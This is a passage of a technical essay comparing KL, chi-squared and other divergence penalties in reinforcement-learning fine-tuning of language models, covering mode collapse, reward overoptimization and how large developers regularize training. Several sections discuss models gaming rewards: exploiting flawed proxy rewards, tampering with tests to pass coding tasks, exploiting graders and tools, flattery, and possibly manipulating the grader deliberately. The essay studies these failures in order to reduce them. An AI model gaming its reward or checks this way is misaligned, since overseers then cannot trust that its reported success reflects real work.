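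With KL in either direction, or any other f-divergence, the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's probability ratio between two answers that have the same reward. If the reference policy uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the ideal policy does too, however small β is.

When rewards differ, β determines which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which a common answer earns 0.75 and a rarer one earns 1, with log reference probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. Under reverse KL, the two become equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In simulation, the more likely answer switched from the common one to the rarer one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the probability ratio by about 10⁴³.

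The direction still matters in that last case. Under forward KL, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability of β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one and is at most β above the highest reward. An answer whose reward is g below the highest keeps at least β/(β + g) of its probability under π_ref. With g = 0.1 and β = 0.001, it keeps at least about 1%, while under reverse KL it effectively disappears. GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds exactly for equal rewards but only loosely for unequal ones.

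They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random choice of 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. They ran each KL direction at five values of β. All but one of the plotted reverse KL runs, which cover several values of β and several seeds, collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the reference policy already preferred. The ideal policy would have given both answers some probability and never favored the one that started out rarer, so training noise must have contributed to the collapse.

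Li and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a model that could write database queries in five styles. After training with reverse KL, the model used one style for most of its answers, while training with forward KL preserved more of the styles. If the styles were equally accurate, the ideal policy would keep their original proportions under either penalty, so this difference also probably comes from the training process.

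GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward. They pick a common correct answer z as an anchor and give every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ).

Rarer answers get a larger bonus, and under reverse KL all good answers become equally likely. On the 1-or-2 task, this kept both answers in use without reducing accuracy, and it worked with either KL direction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly traces the collapse to the reward objective, which a KL penalty only opposes. It divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability.

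Such a bonus is safe only if the check is reliable. In the earlier three-response example, the rare exploit would have received the largest bonus. So a method that preserves diversity when the reward is correct can worsen overoptimization when the reward is flawed.

### When one strategy takes over

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study a more severe failure, in which accuracy itself drops abruptly late in training. They group answers into strategies, which are sets that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. In their tests on maths problems, the strategies roughly matched recognizable solution methods.

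One of their theorems covers KL and Jensen–Shannon drift penalties. Let Δ be the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies. For any small ε, the ideal policy uses the best strategy at least 1 − ε of the time once Δ/β exceeds a finite threshold.

The general solution for f-divergences gives the threshold directly. If the best strategy starts with a share q and all the others tie for second, the threshold is

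f′( (1 − ε)/q ) − f′( ε/(1 − q) ).

This is finite for every divergence considered so far, so the result holds for all of them, not only KL and Jensen–Shannon. But the thresholds differ greatly. The table gives them for a best strategy that grows from 25% to 99%. Each threshold is divided by f″(1) so that all the penalties have equal strength near the reference policy.

| Divergence | Scaled reward gap needed, Δ / (β f″(1)) |
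|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 3.9 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 4.8 |
| Reverse KL | 5.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 8.2 |
| Forward KL | 75 |

Chi-squared, the strongest restraint on rare exploits, is the weakest defence against concentration here, because it charges little for abandoning common responses.

If one method succeeds 90% of the time and the others 80%, the gap is 0.1. At β = 0.001, the scaled gap exceeds every threshold in the table. At β = 0.01, the other methods keep about 7% of the probability under forward KL and 0.01% under reverse KL. Penalty strength can therefore matter more than the choice of divergence, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue, but the choice still matters over a range of β.

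The theorem also assigns each strategy a single reward. A policy that could separate right answers from wrong ones within each strategy would keep the right answers from every strategy, and the reward gap would vanish. The theorem therefore applies when training can't separate them.

In their experiments on Qwen and Phi models, GRPO collapsed with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. A larger β might have prevented this, since raising β makes the theorem's condition harder to meet. We also can't tell from these runs whether the collapse came from a badly concentrated optimum or from unstable training on the way to it.

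### An ablation that favors reverse KL

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 12,000 maths problems with either a reverse or a forward KL penalty. Reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six benchmarks and averaged 52.4%, against 47.8% for forward KL. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Li and colleagues' argument. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the policy more random than is useful for maths.

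The result is fragile, because a change that should have been nearly neutral moved reverse KL's average as much as switching direction did. A second pair of runs subtracted an average penalty from each token's penalty, which was meant to reduce noise without changing the objective. Reverse KL's average fell to 47.9% and forward KL's to 46.4%. The ablation also has only one result for each combination, so it can't show whether forward KL needed a different coefficient.

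Both penalties used versions of the k3 estimator, whose sum over future tokens is never negative, as Yao and colleagues note. If they weighted each token's gradient directly by that sum, neither run followed the gradient of its stated divergence. For reverse KL, this would be the option that Shah and colleagues found led to collapse.

In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues varied where the penalty enters training. GRPO usually adds it to the loss one token at a time, which does not account for how an early token affects later drift. Their method subtracts β times the sum of the log density ratios from the current token onward, after GRPO has normalized the rewards. This raised average pass@16 from 61.8% to 72.6% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but lowered it from 68.3% to 66.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalization made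 training collapse at all three model sizes. The implementation of a reverse KL penalty can therefore matter more than the choice between forward and reverse KL did in the ablation.

These experiments also show that training doesn't always reduce diversity. Even without a KL penalty, GRPO raised all three models' pass@16 above its starting value on every benchmark.

### Allocation, sampling and optimization

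When rewards are only 0 or 1, every f-divergence gives the same set of ideal policies for a single prompt, as shown earlier. Measured differences must therefore come from how a penalty divides drift among prompts, from the limited number of sampled answers, or from how training approaches the optimum.

**Allocation.** In the earlier example with two prompts, a β that raises success on the easy one from 50% to 99% raises it on the hard one from 1% to 50% under reverse KL. For forward KL, the success rate p satisfies

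(1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p = 1/β,

where q is the starting rate, and the hard problem reaches 98% when the easy one reaches 99%. Jensen–Shannon brings it to 97%. This is a real advantage at a shared β, but it fades as β shrinks. At β = 0.01, reverse KL multiplies the odds of success by about 10⁴³, so the ideal policy solves both problems almost every time. Since Li and colleagues used a reverse KL coefficient of 0.01, ideal allocation probably doesn't explain their results. The explicit split between mastered and unmastered problems might.

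GRPO also affects allocation. It divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group of answers, and Yao and colleagues show that this weights the reward gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on the problem. The weight is 2 when the success rate is 50% and about 10 when it is 1%, so the same KL penalty is about a fifth as strong, relative to the reward, on the harder problem.

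If the policy uses a method 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight sampled answers won't include it. In those groups, training can reinforce only the other methods, and a penalty computed on the same answers can't directly restore the missing one. Stored answers from the reference policy keep that method in the training data. Li and colleagues changed both the divergence and the source of the answers, so their main comparison can't separate the two effects. Running forward and reverse KL on both stored and fresh answers, with a full sweep of coefficients for each of the four combinations, could separate them.

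A real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, which answers every problem correctly and keeps every correct method. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this case. Suppose a network can reach either a varied policy that is 98% correct at a reverse KL of 1 nat, or a narrow one that is 99.9% correct at 4 nats. If the penalty has weight β, the narrow policy scores higher when its 0.019 gain in accuracy exceeds the added penalty of 3β, which happens when β is below about 0.006. A small β can therefore favor collapse even though the ideal policy is diverse. This could also explain why reverse KL penalties in the ARMOR experiment reduced reverse KL much more than forward KL.

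Kruszewski and colleagues' main experiment is the clearest evidence that a divergence can matter in this way. They define the target in advance as the reference policy with all incorrect answers removed, then train the policy to match it. The divergence measures distance from this target instead of from the reference policy, and every α-divergence has the same exact solution. Their α runs in the opposite direction from Li and colleagues', with forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. Values of α near 1 gave high pass@1, while α = 0.25 gave the best pass@256 and beat GRPO with the strong KL penalty across the range of k.

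The target is identical, so a different ideal policy can't explain these results. They could reflect noisy estimates, the path of training or the limits of the network. Small values of α were also unstable without clipping. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest starting with a low α and raising it during training. If the final policy stays more diverse than one trained at a high α throughout, the path of training matters. If the two policies end up alike, the limits of the network are the more likely cause.

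## Whether small synthetic experiments predict large-scale training

The experiments that compared chi-squared and KL penalties on human preference data used language models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a Moonshot AI model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of which are active for each token. Large-scale training also differs in where its rewards come from, how long it runs, and whether it penalizes drift from a reference policy. Results from small models can still carry over if proxy rewards have the same kinds of errors at both scales and policies drift by similar amounts.

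### What a gold reward can stand for

A gold reward model is cheap to query, gives the same answer every time, and can score every checkpoint of every run. But it is also a learned model. Let T be the score that people would give a response after careful thought, G the gold score and P the proxy score. The proxy's full error is then

P − T = (P − G) + (G − T),

and a synthetic experiment measures only the first part. When the gold model labels the proxy's training data, the proxy also learns the gold model's mistakes, and a policy can exploit these without losing any gold reward. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Even human labels can differ from what people want, and they cite a robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also warn that their synthetic setting might not transfer because reward models correlate with one another.

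In *Lecture 9* of the RLHF course, Lambert describes a design by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic that avoids synthetic labels. They split human preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. They then trained the policy against one model and tested it with the other.

| Source of the gold score | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model that labelled the proxy's data, as in Gao and colleagues | The proxy's failures to learn those labels | All of the gold model's own errors |
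| A separately trained reward model, as in Laidlaw and colleagues | Errors that only the proxy makes | Errors that both models make |
| A model trained on the other half of the human data | Errors due to the particular sample of comparisons | Biases that run through all the labels |
| A judge model, as in the χPO experiment | Disagreements between proxy and judge | The judge's own biases |
| People | Anything that labelers notice | Flaws that labelers can't see |

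An error shared by the gold model and the proxy can reverse a comparison between divergences. In the three-response example, suppose that people would give the rare exploit C a score of −2, but the proxy and the gold model both give it +2. At a drift of 1.36 nats, reverse KL would score slightly higher than chi-squared under the gold model but much lower under people's scores. A synthetic experiment whose gold model resembles the proxy can therefore miss the exploits that chi-squared restrains best and understate chi-squared's advantage.

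The opposite mistake is also possible. If C is an excellent but unusual answer and the gold model wrongly scores it −2, chi-squared will appear to win even though people would slightly prefer the reverse KL policy. The gold scores alone don't show which error is more common, so it matters that the two judges in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment seem to have disagreed about the collapsed KL run.

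### Reference penalties in recent large models

Technical reports on large open-weight models from late 2025 and 2026 show no common practice. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL penalty toward a reference policy in its GRPO objective. DeepSeek found that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. The description of the objective gives no coefficients.

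DeepSeek also corrected the penalty's gradient. It multiplies k3, the usual estimate in GRPO, by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. On fresh samples, the gradient of this product has a multiplier of log u, the same as when k2 is used in the loss. Without the correction, a token that is 100 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model gets a multiplier of −99 instead of −4.6. DeepSeek says such updates make training unstable. A small study and a large developer may therefore be using different penalties even when both report a KL penalty.

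*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, drops the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". This stage covers maths, science, code and problems that require tools, all with pass-or-fail rewards. A later stage trains on general tasks and includes learned reward models, but its description doesn't mention whether it has a KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert treats GLM-5 as having removed the penalty entirely, which goes somewhat further than the report.

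According to Lambert, Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. But Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that Moonshot's published 2025 methods fit log policy ratios to rewards with a squared loss, which in effect keeps each new policy near the previous one. The two accounts are compatible if Lambert's "reference policy" means a fixed starting model.

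Some developers drop the penalty for reasons that have little to do with reward exploitation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained a model for science and maths problems without it because the policy and reference models together didn't fit in the memory of the two GPUs used. In TMax, a training recipe for computer-terminal agents, Lambert and co-workers found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered reward, so they set β to zero.

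Removing the penalty can sometimes hurt training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a reverse KL penalty of 0.04 in small models trained from scratch with a reward only at the end of each attempt. But there was no separate reference model, so the penalty measured drift from the policy that had generated the responses. Its purpose was to keep updates from moving too far from the data they relied on, which is different from protecting against a flawed reward.

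### Regularization without a fixed reference

Large developers who drop the reference penalty still restrain the policy in other ways. GLM-5's reasoning training clips updates, as PPO does, and ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. Lambert argues that for agents that use tools, drift from the policy that generated the data is now a bigger problem than drift from the starting model. In TMax, instability increased once tasks took more than 10 turns and did not appear in tasks with fewer than five.

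The DPPO method replaces PPO's limit on each token's probability ratio with a limit on total variation, an f-divergence that measures how much probability has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, its ratio doubles, but very little probability moves. A rise from 0.5 to 0.59 moves 900 times as much probability but changes the ratio by only 18%. PPO with a typical limit of 20% would restrain the first change and allow the second.

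Divergences also appear at the end of training, when developers merge several models into one. To produce the final model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trained specialists with GRPO, then minimized

Σ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ),

where πᵢ is one of more than ten specialists and wᵢ is its weight. This is reverse KL again, but measured from the specialists instead of the starting model. GLM-5 ends with a similar stage to recover skills lost along the way, with checkpoints from earlier stages as the teachers. Neither procedure protects against overoptimization in the teachers. If a specialist has learned an exploit, a student that matches it perfectly has learned the exploit too.

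Training on a model's own samples may also limit drift without an explicit penalty. Lambert reports that Shenfeld and colleagues found that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those closest to the starting model in KL. This could explain why developers can sometimes do without a reference penalty. Staying close to the starting model does not rule out exploits, because a harmful change can be small in KL.

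For pass-or-fail tasks, these practices make much of the dispute irrelevant. If the best reverse KL coefficient is zero, setting the chi-squared coefficient to zero works equally well, because neither penalty is then applied. The dispute still matters for writing, advice and conversation, where the reward comes from a learned model. Lambert says KL penalties play a smaller role partly because verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning, agent and human-preference training in one stage, so its KL penalty applies both where a model judges the answers and where a program checks them.

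### Why developers might reset the reference

Some developers keep a KL penalty but update the reference model during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's earlier GRPO models and ProRL, a recipe for long reasoning runs, as examples, and offer a theoretical reason for doing this. Their analysis uses the true reward and exact gradients, so neither a flawed proxy reward nor sampling noise affects the results.

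They construct a problem with one prompt, on which the base model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training first makes that response exponentially rarer, even while average reward rises. Each update changes a response's score in proportion to its current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. The score of a common, fairly good response can therefore rise faster than that of a rarer, better one. Once the best response is very rare, its gradient is close to zero and training stalls.

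To finish within ε of the best possible reward, the policy has to pass through a point where the optimal response has a probability of about exp(−c/√ε), for some constant c. With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, for example, that would be 1 in 22,000. A reverse KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this at any strength. Finishing that close to the optimum requires a penalty coefficient β of order ε, and a penalty that weak counteracts the decline only after the response has become very rare. A chi-squared penalty would probably be no better, because it penalizes letting a response's probability fall toward zero less than reverse KL does.

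The remedy is to combine a strong penalty with regular resets of the reference policy. The policy then moves only a short distance from its reference in each round, so it keeps producing the best responses, and it can still reach the optimum over successive rounds. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove this for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO in which the policy learns weights on fixed features.

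When the proxy is flawed, however, the developer wants to avoid reaching its optimum. The theorem supports resets when the reward is reliable, but it can't explain why resets raised gold reward in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with learned rewards.

### Which differences should widen or narrow the gap

**Policy size** probably matters little by itself. Gao and colleagues expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster, but they found almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A stronger starting model needs to drift less, which should make the choice of divergence matter less. In the experiments with reference resets, the resets helped every policy except the strongest.

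**Reward-model quality** has opposing effects on the gap between divergences. A more accurate reward model leaves fewer errors to exploit, which narrows the gap at a given drift. But it also makes more drift worthwhile, and the gap grows with drift. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, raising a/b from 2 to 2.5 moves the peak in true reward from about 7 nats to 20. A more accurate reward model may also make different kinds of errors. It can rank ordinary answers almost perfectly and still overrate a few strange ones, and this pattern favors chi-squared.

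More optimization should widen the gap if it moves the policy further from its starting point. DeepSeek trained the final version of V3.2 for thousands of reinforcement learning steps. But longer training doesn't always increase drift. In a run that Lambert presents as healthy, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained without a KL penalty. KL rose at first and then fluctuated, while reward kept climbing over about a million attempts.

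**Refreshing the reward model** should narrow the gap. Gao and colleagues estimate its effect by assuming that a and b stay the same in each round and that d, the square root of KL, adds up across rounds. With k equal rounds, each gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), so the total is

R(d) = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k).

The peak is then k times as high and occurs at k times the distance d. Gao and colleagues expect this scaling to fail beyond some number of rounds, and Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimization shrank over four rounds but did not disappear. Under the same assumptions, a policy that drifts 20 nats in four rounds moves 1.25 nats in each. The divergences produce more similar policies over such short distances, although they gave very different results at 1.36 nats in the three-response example.

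DeepSeek-V4 takes refreshing further. The policy itself judges answers to tasks that are hard to verify, replacing a separate reward model that outputs a number, and it trains on judging and answering together. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scores highly robust, but a policy and a judge with the same parameters may share blind spots. The formulas for optimal policies assume a fixed proxy, so we can't use them to predict whether the choice of divergence matters more or less when the judge changes during training.

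**Combining several rewards** should usually narrow the gap. Suppose the reward is the average of three scores between 0 and 1. An exploit that gets 1 from one scorer and 0.2 from each of the others averages 0.47, while a good answer that gets 0.8 from all three averages 0.8. The exploit no longer has the highest reward, so a penalty isn't needed to prevent it. *GLM-5* combines fixed rules, scalar reward models and models that write out evaluations for a similar reason. It describes the scalar models as efficient but more open to exploitation, and the written evaluations as more robust but noisier.

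A combination of objectives can still fail if one of them is too easy to improve. Lambert suspects this happened with the flattering GPT-4o update, since reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective moves most easily. Flattery was probably not rare in the starting model. If so, the policy could increase it without extreme density ratios, and a chi-squared penalty would have offered little extra protection.

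**Long tasks with tools** greatly widen the gap between the chi-squared and reverse KL penalties if the penalty applies to a whole attempt, because chi-squared grows much faster with length. If each of 20,000 tokens independently contributes a chi-squared divergence of 0.001, the total is about 480 million, while the total reverse KL is only about 10 nats. A developer would probably have to apply the penalty to each token separately. The two penalties would then differ mainly at the few tokens where the policy has changed sharply. For such tasks, the choice between penalizing tokens, whole attempts or visited states may matter more than the choice of divergence.

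**Graders that a policy can exploit quickly** may leave no gap between divergences. Suppose that before training, a model solves a hard programming task properly 0.1% of the time and passes by tampering with the tests 1% of the time. Both kinds of answer get a reward of 1, so tampering stays ten times as common as honest success under every f-divergence. As β falls, tampering approaches 91% of answers, with a KL divergence of only 4.5 nats from the starting model. A larger β reduces tampering, but it reduces honest solutions in the same proportion.

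The divergences can still differ in how they treat hard and easy tasks. With one β for all prompts, chi-squared allows much less change than reverse KL on tasks where passing answers start out rare. It would therefore slow both the spread of tampering and any real learning on those tasks. Lambert reports that models trained at scale already exploit graders, test harnesses and tools. Fixing the grader is likely to reduce this kind of exploit more than changing the divergence would.

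### How well trends have carried over so far

The best argument for transfer is that overoptimization has changed smoothly with scale. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves across a thousandfold range of reward model sizes and saw visually similar results on a second task, question answering in the WebGPT setup. Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same rise and fall with human judges. The algebra that separates the divergences also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed across responses, not on model size, and that distribution might change slowly as models grow.

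A reward model's validation loss might predict how well it withstands optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. More passes over the same comparisons did not raise gold reward, while four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. If validation loss predicted robustness at scale, a developer could study overoptimization with less compute by using a small proxy with the same validation loss as a large one. But validation loss is an average over ordinary responses, so it might miss the rare, high-scoring errors that matter most in choosing between chi-squared and reverse KL.

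The trends also don't hold at the smallest scales. Gao and colleagues left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because they were barely better than chance and didn't follow the pattern. Reward models of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The trends could similarly fail at much larger sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mostly to responses that differ from the reward model's training data. They think their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and they warn that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can. A policy that can work out how the grader behaves might find exploits that random search would almost never reach. Chi-squared would restrain such exploits better than reverse KL, but only if they start out extremely rare.

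The smooth trends describe how much gold reward one method earns, but the dispute is about the difference between two methods. Suppose extrapolation predicts gains of 1.00 for reverse KL and 1.05 for chi-squared, each with an independent error of 5%. The predicted difference is 0.05, with an error of about 0.07, so an accurate scaling law for each penalty could fail to predict which one earns more gold reward. Measuring the difference directly at several sizes would avoid much of this error, because both methods could share the same prompts, proxy and judges.

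### An informative experiment without large-scale training

The optimal policy under each penalty is a reweighting of the reference policy's responses. A developer can therefore approximate both policies for a very large model by sampling from it, without training it. Aouad and colleagues used this approach with exponential tilting. Extending it to chi-squared would isolate the effect of the divergence from the effects of training:

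1. Choose a small and a large model from the same open-weight family, both before reinforcement learning. Use the same strong reward model as the proxy for both.
2. Sample 2,048 responses from each model for each of 1,100 prompts, and score them with the proxy.
3. Weight the responses by the optimal density ratio under each penalty. Choose β separately for each penalty so that both reach an average reverse KL of 1, 2 and 4 nats.
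4. At each drift, draw one response per prompt under each weighting. Ask people which they prefer, without showing them the scores.

With 1,100 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the test could detect a true rate of 53%, which is about two standard errors above 50%. Testing three drift levels on two models would require 6,600 human judgments. Collecting them would be expensive, but much less so than repeatedly training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

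The sample size limits how much drift the experiment can cover. At a drift of 4 nats on a prompt, the 2,048 weighted responses are equivalent to at most about 37 independent ones. The sample will also miss most exploits that occur less than once in several thousand responses. To include some of them, the developer could train a policy on the proxy without a penalty and add its responses to the pool. The developer can compute the probability of any response under both models, and so can correct the weights for the mixed pool.

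If people prefer the chi-squared responses by a similar margin for both models, the small experiments are a reasonable guide to how the choice of divergence affects ideal policies. If the margin grows with model size, the small experiments understate the importance of that choice. If people show no preference for the chi-squared responses with either model, even with the added exploits, any advantage of chi-squared would have to come from rarer errors, larger drift or the path of training.

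Testing the path of training requires at least one pair of large runs, and an old technique would make them easier to compare. Lambert writes that the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL and adjusted β during training to reach it. Each adjustment changed β by at most 2%, so doubling it took about 35 adjustments. A developer could use this controller for both penalties, with the same reverse KL target, and get two policies at equal drift without a full sweep. Tracking the largest density ratios would also help, because reverse KL can miss rare exploits.
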